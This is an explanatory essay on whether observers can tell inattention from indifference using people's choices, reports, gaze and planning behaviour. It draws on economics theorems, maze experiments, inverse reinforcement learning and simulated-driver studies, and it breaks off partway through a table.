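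Checking reports against a standard that doesn't come from choices requires knowing the weights in advance. This is possible with a language model because researchers can train weights into it. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) did this with two versions of GPT-4o, for choices such as which condo to buy. The weights the trained models reported correlated with the weights they had learned at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the untrained versions correlated with those same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about condos can't explain the result. However, this doesn't show how accurate people's reports are.

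Even a perfect match between reports and choices would confirm only the effective weight, without separating inattention from indifference. Morris and colleagues' scale ran from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices". Ines cares a lot about noise but barely noticed it. If she gives a low answer, it will match the fitted weight but make her seem indifferent. If she gives a high answer because she hates noise, it will count as a mistake.

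Asking two questions might work better. Cash and Oppenheimer told people to report the weights they had used while choosing, not how important the attributes seemed to them now. A researcher could ask for both and estimate attention by dividing the first answer by the second. The researcher could use Ines's past choices to check only her first answer. To check the second, the researcher would have to point out the noise to her and see how her choices change.

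### Where reports and choices disagree

Self-reports look less accurate in other studies. Dhami fitted models to magistrates' bail decisions, and some of these models relied on cues that bail law does not mention. The magistrates did not report these cues as influential. They may have been unaware of using them, or reluctant to admit it because the law does not mention them. The models may also have been wrong, since quite different models can fit the same bail decisions.

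Burglars were better at reporting what they relied on. In *Simply criminal*, Snook, Dhami and Kavanagh (2011) showed 40 burglars 20 photographs each and asked whether anyone was at home. Most correctly named the cue that mattered most in the model of their own decisions. This was generally whether a vehicle was outside, which an observer might also have guessed. What the burglars said about each photograph matched their models better than their overall importance ratings for eight cues did, so asking about particular decisions may work better than asking for a summary.

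Questions asked soon after a choice could be especially useful when people ignore an attribute only some of the time. In simulations from *Stated or inferred attribute non-attendance*, when people occasionally ignored one attribute, the estimated weights on all the others were distorted. The distortion disappeared when people were asked after every choice and the attribute's weight was set to zero whenever they reported ignoring it. But the simulated people always told the truth, whereas real people often respond to attributes they say they ignored, as the rail travellers did with wi-fi.

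Reports and fitted weights can also disagree because they refer to different things. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who said how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy in a chatbot's answers, and then rated real answers. People who prioritised a quality favoured answers from chatbots that other people had perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a text-based measure of it. The text-based result alone would look like poor self-knowledge, but the measure may be at fault. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem because their tables and questions named the same attributes.

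The most negative recent result comes from Farber's (2026) undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table*. Farber asked 471 people to make 27 choices between foods described by nine attributes, and to rank the attributes. Only 12.9% gave their top rank to the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

This is weak evidence that people lack insight. There were only three choices per attribute, so the estimate of someone's top attribute may often have been wrong, in which case even a person with perfect self-knowledge would not match it. Farber could not identify a systematic strategy for 53.8% of the participants. People may also have ranked attributes by how much they think each should matter in food. Still, the film study shows that accuracy can be much lower in one domain than in another, and food could be a domain where it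 is low.

### Watching where people look

Eye trackers record where people look, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say. Mouse tracking is a cheaper alternative. The screen hides each entry in a table until the participant moves the pointer over it, and the computer records which entries the participant uncovers, in what order and for how long. If Ines never uncovers the noise rating, she can't have used it. But uncovering entries takes effort, so she might skip a rating that she would have read if the whole table were visible.

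Combining these records with choices gives four possible results, three of which are ambiguous or surprising.

| | Choices respond to the attribute | Choices do not respond to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The person looked at it** | They probably used it | They were indifferent, or read it without using it |
| **The person seemed not to look** | They took it in at a glance, or guessed it from something else | They missed it, or skipped it because it doesn't matter to them |

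*Using eye tracking to account for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments* (2018) found cases in both cells of the bottom row. People chose between coffees with different prices and sustainability labels, and the researchers judged whether someone had visually ignored an attribute by how many times their eyes settled on it. Some of the labels that people visually ignored had no effect on their choices. But people who visually ignored the price still responded to it, under every definition of "visually ignored" that the researchers tried. A single glance may be enough to read a price, but a cut-off of two glances would count someone who glanced once as having ignored it.

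Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper (2020), in *Inferring attribute non-attendance using eye tracking in choice-based conjoint analysis*, instead used people's choices to estimate how likely they were to have ignored an attribute, and related that probability to where they had looked. This treats gaze as a clue to inattention without assuming that looking at an attribute is the same as using it. People also look at things for other reasons, such as reading across a row to reach the entry they want.

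Gaze also depends partly on value. *A Bounded Rationality Model of Information Search and Choice in Preference Measurement* assumes that people direct their gaze by anticipating which information will help them choose well. Adding eye movements to the analysis improved predictions of new choices and made shorter questionnaires possible. But if people look at what they expect to be useful, then Tom, who hardly minds noise, has less reason than Ines to check the noise rating. If someone never looks at it, an eye tracker can't show whether they decided long ago that noise doesn't matter or have no idea that the street is loud.

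## What theorems say about recovering attention from choices

Eye trackers and questionnaires add to what choices reveal. Economists have also proved theorems about how much choices could reveal without that help. Most of these theorems are about attention to options, such as which flats Ines noticed on a website, and not about attention to considerations, such as the noise outside a flat. (Economists call the options a person notices their "consideration set", which is confusing here because its members are flats.)

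The basic negative result is that if attention can take any form, any pattern of choices fits any ranking of the options. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) show this in one line in *Revealed Attentional Interference*. Suppose Ines picks a flat in Ash Street 70% of the time, one in Birch Street 20% and one in Cedar Street 10%. She may like Ash best, but she could also like Cedar best if she notices only Ash 70% of the time, only Birch 20% and only Cedar 10%. When she notices only one flat, she has nothing to compare it with, so her preferences cannot affect what she picks.

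### Learning from choice reversals

An observer who wants to learn more has to assume something about how attention works. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) assumes that removing an option the person had not noticed does not change which options they notice. This is true, for example, of someone searching for a flat who reads only the first page of results, because removing a flat from the second page does not change the first.

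Suppose Ines makes the choices below. She picks Ash over Birch, Birch over Cedar and Cedar over Ash, so no fixed ranking could explain her choices if she noticed every flat. The last two columns show what she could be noticing under two different rankings.

| Flats on offer | Her choice | Notices, if she ranks Cedar, Ash, Birch | Notices, if she ranks Ash, Birch, Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
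| All three | Ash | Ash and Birch | All three |
| Ash and Birch | Ash | Both | Both |
| Birch and Cedar | Birch | Birch | Both |
| Ash and Cedar | Cedar | Both | Cedar |

Removing Birch from the full list changes her choice from Ash to Cedar. If she had not noticed Birch, removing it would have made no difference, so she must have noticed it. She still picked Ash, so she prefers Ash to Birch. Cedar's rank remains unknown. It could be her favourite, which she overlooks whenever Birch is on the list, or her least favourite, which she picks only because she overlooks Ash once Birch is gone.

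This reasoning can overturn the obvious interpretation of someone's choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which has room for two products. A and B come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and the shop puts B and C in the first aisle whenever they are in stock. D goes there only if there is space left. The shopper never picks A when B is in stock, and she picks B when only A and B are in stock. Under a rule proposed by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, B would count as better for her than A.

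When all four products are in stock, a shopper picks C. When B sells out, A moves into the first aisle and she picks A. When C sells out too, D moves in and she picks D. The first change shows that she prefers C to B, and the second that she prefers A to C. She therefore prefers A to B, even though she never saw them together and so never picked A over B.

The method needs reversals like these. If someone's choices are perfectly consistent, it recovers nothing, because they may have noticed every option or only the ones they picked. Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, applied the method to experimental data and recovered no preferences for 63% of the participants. When they added the assumption that everyone notices at least two options, they recovered an average of nine out of 45 possible comparisons per person, about a third of what assuming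 full attention would have given. Fewer than 1% of the people whose choices fitted the original model failed to fit the stricter one, so most of the extra knowledge came from the assumption rather than the choices.

### When attention varies from day to day

People do not notice the same options every time. Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, allow for this by giving each set of options a probability of being the set the person notices. They assume *monotonic attention*, which means that removing an option cannot make the person less likely to notice any set that did not contain it:

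> μ(T | S) ≤ μ(T | S without a), whenever a is in S but not in T

Here S is the full list of options, T is a subset of S, and μ(T | S) is the probability that the person notices exactly the options in T when offered S.

Suppose Ines picks Ash 60% of the time when all three flats are available, but only 40% of the time once Birch is gone. Removing Birch cannot make her less likely to notice any given set of flats that excludes it. So when all three were available, she picked Ash without noticing Birch at most 40% of the time. She therefore noticed both and picked Ash at least 20% of the time, which means she must prefer Ash to Birch. The pattern is unusual because, if she always noticed every flat, removing Birch could not make her less likely to pick Ash.

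Other assumptions are just as plausible. Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Overload*, assume that lengthening a list never makes any option already on it more likely to be noticed. Monotonic attention does not imply this, and the two assumptions can lead an observer to infer different preferences from the same choices. In an experiment on modes of travel, the researchers used a version of their model that let preferences differ between people and accounted for list order. For each pair of options, the model's estimate of the share of people who preferred one to the other closely matched the participants' own rankings.

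Choices can also put an upper limit on how effective an attention shifter was. If a website highlights Ash on every visit, and Ines picks Ash 30% of the time even though it is her favourite, then the highlight caught her attention at most 30% of the time. Cheung and colleagues find that in several versions of their model, choices provide only an upper limit. Adding the assumption of monotonic attention gives a lower limit in one version.

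### From options to attributes

Someone who overlooks noise can still notice every flat, so removing a flat does not directly test whether she noticed the noise. The equivalent test would be to remove the information about noise from the descriptions. Basu Mallik and colleagues base their theorems on data of this kind, which show what people choose when the descriptions contain different sets of attributes.

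Both of their rules give each attribute an attention number and a ranking of the options (here, flats) without ties. The *multiplicative attention rule* calculates a factor for each flat on each attribute, then multiplies each flat's factors together. If the flat ranks first on an attribute, the factor is the attention to that attribute. Otherwise, it is (1 − attention) / (number of other flats). The *additive attention rule* gives points by rank. With three flats, the best gets 3, the next 2 and the last 1. The rule multiplies a flat's points on each attribute by the attention to that attribute, averages the results over the attributes, and divides by the total points for all ranks, which is 6 for three flats.

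In their example, restated here with flats, attention is 0.6 to rent and 0.9 to noise. Ash is best on rent, Birch is best on noise, and Cedar is worst on both.

| Choice | Multiplicative rule | Additive rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ash | 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% | (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9) ÷ 12 = 30% |
| Birch | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | (2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.9) ÷ 12 = 32.5% |
| Cedar | 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% | (1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 12 = 12.5% |
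| No flat | 78% | 25% |

Under the multiplicative rule, people often choose nothing. Even a flat that ranked first on ten attributes, each with an attention of 0.9, would be chosen only 35% of the time. Basu Mallik and colleagues interpret this as reflecting the mental effort of going through many attributes.

An observer can recover the attention numbers and rankings by showing one attribute at a time. If Ines sees a single flat described only by its noise rating, under both rules she takes it with probability 0.9, which is her attention to noise. If she then sees Ash and Birch with only their noise ratings, she picks Birch 90% of the time and Ash 10% under the multiplicative rule. Under the additive rule, she picks Birch 60% of the time, Ash 30%, and neither 10%. Under either rule, the observer can infer that Birch ranks above Ash on noise.

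No other values fit these choices. The single flat fixes the attention number at 0.9, and reversing the ranking would swap the two flats' percentages. Both rankings could fit only if the percentages were equal, which would require an attention number of 0.5 under the multiplicative rule or 0 under the additive rule, and the rules do not allow either value.

Unfortunately, those are the values an observer would most need to allow for. With an attention of 0.5 under the multiplicative rule, Ines would be equally likely to choose either of two flats. The same would be true if she never noticed the noise, or noticed it and did not care.

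It is also doubtful that the recovered number measures attention. Both rules assume that Ines is as likely to accept a deafening flat as a silent one when she sees only one flat and its noise rating. If she hates noise, she will probably refuse the deafening one, and her choices will contradict the model. If she accepts both equally often, that may reflect how badly she needs a flat.

The rules also assume that attention stays the same, but showing people only the noise level can draw their attention to noise, just as giving radiologists a list of signs can draw their attention to those signs. Basu Mallik and colleagues suggest that online shops already have suitable data because shoppers can filter products by attribute. But shoppers choose their own filters, so someone who filters by noise has already shown that she cares about it.

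Attention to attributes can also produce reversals that look like changes in attention to options. With the same attention numbers, under the additive rule, Ines picks Birch 40% of the time and Ash 35% when they are the only flats. If a third flat is added that is worse than Ash on both attributes but has a better rent than Birch, Ash becomes more popular than Birch, with 30% against 27.5%. The extra flat changes the points, while attention to rent and noise stays fixed. Masatlioglu and colleagues explain such reversals by supposing that the person overlooks one of the original options until the extra one appears.

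### Properties that motivate people

In the theory Dietrich and List (2016) present in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, each person has a set of properties that motivate them in each situation, and a ranking of bundles of properties that stays the same across situations. The person sees each option as a bundle of its motivating properties and picks the option with the highest-ranked bundle. The theory does not require anyone to remove attributes from descriptions.

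They illustrate this with guests choosing fruit from a basket. Bonnie always takes the biggest fruit. Pauline politely avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and considers size only after that. William behaves like Pauline unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, whose smell makes him behave like Bonnie.

| Basket | Bonnie | Pauline | William |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two small apples and a big banana | Banana | Apple | Apple |
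| The same, plus a small chocolate-covered pear | Banana | Apple | Banana |

An observer who saw only the first basket could not tell Pauline from William. The second basket shows that William's politeness depends on the situation. The theory keeps his ranking of bundles fixed, so it attributes the difference to politeness having motivated him the first time but not the second. It allows such a change only if the situations differ, as they do here because of the chocolate.

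Dietrich and List's theory recovers something closer to whether a property has any effective weight in a situation than to whether the person noticed it. They describe the motivating properties as the ones a person cares about in a given situation, although they also write that William "forgets about politeness", which sounds like inattention. In another of their examples, yoghurt buyers may ignore whether a yoghurt was sustainably produced, and have no reason to care whether its label has an odd number of letters. The theory treats both properties as not motivating.

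Comparing situations reveals more, because if politeness ever changes William's choice, he must care about it at least sometimes. But he may still have had it in mind when he took the banana. Suppose the presence of chocolate is one of the properties that always motivate him, and his fixed ranking favours politeness only in baskets without chocolate. He would then make the same choices while knowing each time whether he was being polite.

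The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a more basic problem. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. You could make the same choice if only the colour of the cup motivated you. An observer could test this by swapping the cups, much as Reynolds separated the triangle from the red background, but would first have to think of colour as a possible reason. Dietrich and List's theory likewise starts from a set of candidate properties chosen by the researcher, and a different set can lead to a different explanation.

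### Many rewards for the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general negative result. They explain behaviour with a reward and a *planner*, the decision procedure that turns the reward into actions. The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

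Attention is part of the planner, so Ines's choices could be explained by a strong dislike of noise with slight attention to it, or by a mild dislike with full attention. Her response when the noise was pointed out does not settle which is right, because an observer could say that she always attended fully, and that noise has a reward of −1 when nobody has mentioned it and −5 when somebody has. Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up allows rewards to depend on the situation in this way.

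Any reward fits any behaviour, because the planner paired with it could ignore the reward and simply do whatever the person does. This is much like supposing that someone noticed only the flat she chose. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to a machine that has to act on the person's behalf. The theorem implies that whatever the machine does, under some reward that fits the person's behaviour it will fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall that any plan could have under any reward.

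Scientists often deal with rival explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct three absurd explanations that are almost as simple as any explanation can be:

| Planner | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Do what Ines does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
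| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what Ines does, 0 for anything else |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what Ines does, 0 for anything else |

Each of these absurd explanations needs a program for Ines's behaviour and a few extra lines. The true explanation must also contain enough information to produce her behaviour, because running the true planner on the true reward does so. So it can't be much shorter than the absurd ones.

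A similar trick reverses what a person wants. It changes the sign of every reward in the true explanation and has the planner change the signs back. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. If Ines hates noise and tends to avoid it, an almost equally simple explanation is that she loves noise and tends to choose the opposite of what she wants.

This reversal shows that simplicity can't pick out the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, seeing an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their proofs depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. The proofs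 cover languages in which basic steps, such as changing a sign, take only a short program.

### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann show that measuring simplicity by running time as well as program length still does not rule out the first explanation in the table. The second and third look inefficient, because their planners have to work out what Ines would do once for every possible action, but the measure does not rule them out either if the planner can read the program that calculates the reward and take a shortcut. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three explanations, but it would allow mixtures of them, as well as the reversed explanation, whose two parts are about as complex as the true ones.

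People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A machine might copy these assumptions, but someone would have to choose whose. Judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and in one experiment some people changed their answers after hearing an argument for the other side.

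In a particular case, fairly modest psychological assumptions can be enough to separate attention from value. An observer might assume that Ines's choices follow the model used for the flats, in which people tend towards the options they prefer, given what they notice. This excludes the version of Ines who loves noise and chooses badly. If the observer also assumes that pointing out the noise changes only her attention, and raises it to 1, they can separate her attention from her values by comparing her choices before and after the remark. In the sales tax case, the assumption that a dollar of tax matters as much as a dollar of price made the same separation possible.

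None of this contradicts the theorem, which shows only that the assumptions cannot be derived from behaviour and simplicity alone. Psychologists can test some of them, for example by checking whether people still avoid noise long after they forgot the remark. But the test itself requires an assumption about how forgetting affects attention and preferences.

Looking inside the person might provide evidence that behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think he will because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimated the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That works only if a variable labelled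 as an estimate from the cards really is one, and human brains have no such labels.

In practice, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, an observer could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. If she then calls only when she will win, most people would conclude that she wants the money. They would be assuming she wants the same thing in both situations and knows how to get it.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually make a much stronger assumption, that people make only random errors. This rules out the absurd explanations, but also systematic mistakes such as overlooking noise. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that researchers can find something in between, making a few assumptions about the planner and the reward and inferring the rest from enough data. Models of how people plan, some of them tested on maze solvers, are one attempt to do this for attention.

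## Maze solvers and simulated drivers: inferring what a planner left out

To infer attention from behaviour, an observer needs some theory of which things people leave out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed one called *value-guided construal*. A *construal* is the simplified version of a situation that a person plans with. Someone crossing a cluttered living room might keep the sofa in mind and leave out the bookshelf. According to the theory, people choose what to leave out by weighing the quality of the resulting plan against the effort of keeping more objects in mind:

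> value of a construal = value of the plan it leads to − number of objects in it

Ho and colleagues calculate the first term by finding the best plan for an imaginary world that contains only the objects in the construal, then working out how well that plan would do in the real world. In their mazes, each step subtracts one point, and so does each obstacle the person keeps in mind.

Suppose the shortest open route to the goal takes 12 steps, and an obstacle blocks what looks like an 8-step route. Someone who leaves out that obstacle plans the 8-step route and gets stuck. Someone who keeps only that obstacle in mind scores roughly −13, losing 12 points for the steps and 1 for the obstacle. Also keeping in mind an obstacle in a far corner would lower the score to −14 without changing the route, so the person should leave it out. The person should also leave out any other obstacle if ignoring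 it would add less than one step to the walk on average.

The theory allows for some randomness, so people usually pick the best construal but sometimes pick another. Adding up the probabilities of all the construals that include an obstacle gives the chance that a person keeps it in mind.

### Asking maze solvers what they noticed

In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, Ho and colleagues highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked people to rate, on an eight-point scale, how aware of each one they had been. They then split the 84 obstacles into high and low groups twice, once by average rating and once by the theory's predictions. The association between the two splits was 0.52, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect.

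This first result supports the theory only moderately. An obstacle's distance from the path a person took also predicted the ratings, and leaving it out worsened the statistical fit about twice as much as leaving out the theory's predictions, so people may simply remember the obstacles they passed.

The researchers therefore designed four mazes with obstacles that were far from the best path but important for choosing it. The obstacles disappeared as soon as people took their first step, so they had to plan the whole route before moving. Afterwards, 78 of them saw two shapes in different places and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The theory predicted what people remembered in this test much better than distance or any other rival predictor did.

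Other participants saw the same mazes without having to plan. Some viewed them as patterns for as long as an earlier participant had spent planning, while waiting for a red dot to appear. Others followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's path. What these people remembered did not fully explain what the planners remembered, and adding the theory's predictions still improved the fit.

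In two further experiments, each obstacle stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over it, and people tended to uncover the obstacles the theory predicted they would attend to. Across all the planning experiments, Ho and colleagues analysed data from 825 people. The evidence comes from what people reported, remembered or uncovered, not from the routes they took. But if the theory is right, an observer can use it to infer from someone's route which obstacles they considered.

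### Obstacles next to important ones

People's attention also depends on where obstacles are. da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed two of the maze experiments and ran a new one with 35 people, who had six seconds to plan each route while looking at the centre of the screen. People who were aware of an obstacle also tended to be aware of its two nearest neighbours, and less aware of the obstacles furthest away. This held after the researchers allowed for how useful each obstacle was.

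Value-guided construal also predicted awareness better when the important obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. The researchers then modified the theory by averaging each obstacle's predicted chance of inclusion with those of obstacles within three squares. This improved the fit in all three sets of data, though in the new experiment it helped only in mazes with important obstacles on both sides.

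Some people favoured one side of the maze whatever the layout. This habit was stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between mazes where the important obstacles were on one side and mazes where they were not. An observer who assumed that everyone leaves out only what is not worth remembering would misjudge these people.

The study also supports the use of awareness ratings. Obstacles that one group rated highly tended to be those that a second group recalled correctly (correlation 0.86) and a third group uncovered with the mouse (0.76). Less favourably for the theory, people solved mazes faster when their ratings departed further from its predictions. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that this may be because one-sided mazes were easier to solve, which the theory does not predict.

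### From a drive back to the driver's attention

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee and colleagues used value-guided construal in reverse to estimate a driver's attentional biases, which are tendencies to notice or overlook certain kinds of object regardless of how much those objects matter. For instance, someone who learned to drive in southern California might tend to overlook ice.

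The simulated driver crosses a small grid containing parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. Reaching the goal earns 100 points. Hitting a cone loses 10 points, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the drive. Ice has no penalty of its own, but a car on ice has a 40% chance of slipping sideways.

The value of a construal is the same as before, but biases make some construals more likely than their value alone would:

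> P(construal) is proportional to exp(value + b₁ × ice patches + b₂ × cones + b₃ × parked cars)

The formula counts only the objects in the construal. b₁ is the driver's bias toward noticing ice, so a negative value means a bias toward ignoring it. The driver picks a construal at the start and uses it to plan the whole drive.

The observer sees the drive but not the construal, and so has to consider every construal the driver might have had:

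> P(drive) = P(C₁) × P(drive if C₁) + P(C₂) × P(drive if C₂) + …

Here C₁ is the first possible construal, and P(drive if C₁) is the product of the probabilities of each action for a driver who plans with C₁. The model has the same structure as the one that sorted commuters into groups, with construals in place of groups. The observer's estimate is the set of biases that makes the observed drives most probable.

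Suppose a road has one patch of ice between two cones and another between two parked cars. A driver loses 2 points by going round either patch. Hitting a parked car leaves the driver about 200 points worse off, including the 100 points they would have earned for reaching the goal.

| | Ice between cones | Ice between parked cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss from driving over it | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.4 × 200 = 80 |
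| Cost of going round it | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of keeping it in mind | 1 | 1 |
| **Net gain from keeping it in mind** | **1** | **77** |
| Chance of keeping it in mind, no bias | 73% | Almost 100% |
| With a bias of −10 | 0.01% | Almost 100% |
| With a bias of −100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

In a similar scene, simulated drivers with a bias of −10 drove over the first patch of ice and avoided the second. Those with a bias of −100 drove over both and risked hitting the parked cars.

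Suppose an observer sees a driver cross the ice between the cones but go round the ice between the cars. If drivers always cross ice they have left out and avoid ice they have in mind, this driver's construal must include only the second patch. The probability of that construal is 27% with no bias, 99.99% with a bias of −10, and almost zero with a bias of −100. But a bias of −50 fits as well as −10 does. From this drive, the observer can infer only that the bias was strong enough to outweigh a gain of 1 point and too weak to outweigh a gain of 77. To narrow the range, the observer needs drives with different stakes.

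### Testing the method on simulated drivers

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers with random biases between −50 and 50. Each driver made five drives in each of 25 scenes. The method recovered the biases for ice and cones well but was less accurate for parked cars.

This is because crashing into a parked car loses so many points that, when one is in the way, a driver with a bias of −50 keeps it in mind almost as reliably as one with a bias of 50. When the parked car is well away from the route, keeping it in mind does not change the driving. The observer therefore often sees the same drive whatever the bias is. Hitting a cone loses only 10 points, so a bias to ignore cones changes the route more often.

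This is awkward because the tendency an observer would most want to detect is overlooking parked cars. A bias that never changes the driving does no harm, but the same driver might later meet a car that poses only a small risk. If the chance of hitting it were 10%, noticing it would be worth about 20 points, and a bias of −50 would outweigh that.

The second test used ten real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless car company. Banerjee and colleagues chose scenes in which one car had to merge, give way or change lanes, and put a simulated driver in control of that car. To save computing time, they used a neural network that had already learned to drive, rather than working out a new plan for each construal. They hid every other vehicle from the network except the one in the construal. The biases concerned the other vehicle's direction and movement, such as whether it was coming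 closer.

They reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 nine-second drives each, or 12 minutes of driving. When they varied the amount of driving from 1.5 to 75 minutes, accuracy improved little after about 12 minutes. A real driver would probably need much longer, because these scenes were hand-picked and each simulated driver drove every scene eight times. Real drivers can also keep more than one other vehicle in mind.

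### Overlooking ice and liking it

A driver who notices everything and enjoys ice could also produce the drive in the example. If crossing a patch were worth 10 points to them, they would cross the ice between the cones and avoid the ice between the cars. But they would also go out of their way to reach ice elsewhere, whereas a driver who overlooks ice would treat it as ordinary road.

Inverse reinforcement learning would explain the driver's behaviour by a reward of this kind. To test this, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 drives by someone with a bias of −10 for ice and 10 for cones. They gave the standard method the true rewards for reaching the goal and for hitting cones and cars. It had to estimate only separate extra rewards for driving on ice and on ice between cones, how random the driver was, and how much the driver discounted the future.

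Even the best-fitting version did not reproduce the behaviour. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A likely reason is that the fitted driver's planning accounts for the risk of slipping, which varies with where the ice is, so a fixed bonus cannot cancel it.

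A separate reward for every square of the grid would have fitted better, but it would be no use on a new road. It would also fail to capture patterns that run through a whole drive. Suppose a road crosses the same sheet of ice twice, and the driver can go round it each time. A driver who has a 50% chance of keeping the ice in mind for the whole drive will either cross it both times or avoid it both times. If the driver instead always has the ice in mind but doesn't care about it, and chooses at random each time, he will cross it exactly once on half of all drives.

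Both drivers cross the ice half the time when they first meet it on a drive, so an observer who saw only those first meetings could not tell the drivers apart. Sequences of choices can therefore carry information about attention that single choices lack. But, as with Ines and the noise, someone who always noticed the ice and minded it only on some days would produce the same pattern.

Sequences also introduce another ambiguity. Suppose a driver earns 5 points for entering a street and loses 5 for leaving it. These rewards cancel for anyone passing through, so they need not change the route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that even unlimited data from one environment leaves adjustments like this undetermined. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recent work has shown that watching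 the same expert in two environments that work differently enough can resolve this ambiguity. But those results apply only if the observer knows how the expert thinks each environment works, and an expert who overlooks ice plans as if the road had none.

Economists study sequences of choices with similar mathematics, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields. When choices look random, these economists usually assume that the person knows something the observer does not. Inattention is the opposite case, because the observer can see the ice but the driver has left it out of the plan.

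The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, as far as Rawat and Rust know, estimated people's route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16% to 24%, so the standard assumption can be useful even if it is false.

### When the construal changes on the way

All the drivers in these tests were simulated, and they chose their construals by the same rule that the method assumes. The tests therefore show that Banerjee and colleagues can recover biases if people follow the rule, but not whether people follow it. The researchers call testing on human behaviour an important next step.

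The rule keeps the construal fixed for the whole drive, which is probably wrong for people. It is also unclear how anyone could find the best construal. To work out how much worse a plan would be if it ignored an obstacle, a person would have to make a plan that includes the obstacle, which defeats the purpose of leaving it out.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people build up the construal as they plan. In this model, a person imagines a path to the goal and looks one step ahead at a time. When the path runs into an obstacle, they add it to the construal and plan a new path from there.

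Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data and compared their model with the best version of value-guided construal, which lets the construal change during planning. The two models predicted people's memory of obstacles about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The new model was much better at predicting which hidden obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other. This makes sense, because nobody can tell how useful a hidden obstacle is before uncovering it.

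They also ran an experiment where the two models make opposite predictions. People saw a ball above a set of bumpers, predicted which of five buckets it would fall into, and then took a memory test on the bumpers. Some bumpers were sure to be in the ball's way but didn't affect which bucket it fell into. Others had a large effect, but the ball had only about a 50% chance of hitting them. People remembered the first kind better, as the new model predicts. Its predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, compared with −0.65 for value-guided construal.

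If drivers build up their construals in this way, a driver might overlook a sheet of ice the first time they encounter it and have it in mind by the second. The observer would then see the driver cross the ice once, and might wrongly conclude that the driver had noticed it all along and did not care.

### When the observer does not know what the person wants

Banerjee and colleagues also assumed that the observer already knows the rewards, so their method does not test whether a driver is inattentive or indifferent. If a driver hit cones on purpose because they did not mind scratching the car, the method would infer a bias to ignore cones. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the opposite error when it mistakes inattention for indifference.

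Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, tried to infer the reward and the construal together. In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she does not realise the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer may conclude that she prefers it.

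The mazes had a pink goal and a yellow goal. They also contained solid-looking blocks with pale squares, called notches, that a person could walk through. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred pink but did not know about the notches. In one maze, the walker could reach pink without a notch and went there. In the other two, pink could be reached only through a notch, and the walker went to yellow.

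A simplified calculation shows how an observer could work out what this walker wants. It assumes that 95% of the time, walkers go to the goal they prefer among those they think they can reach, and that the observer starts with no opinion about the walker.

| Walker | Probability of pink once, then yellow twice |
| --- | --- |
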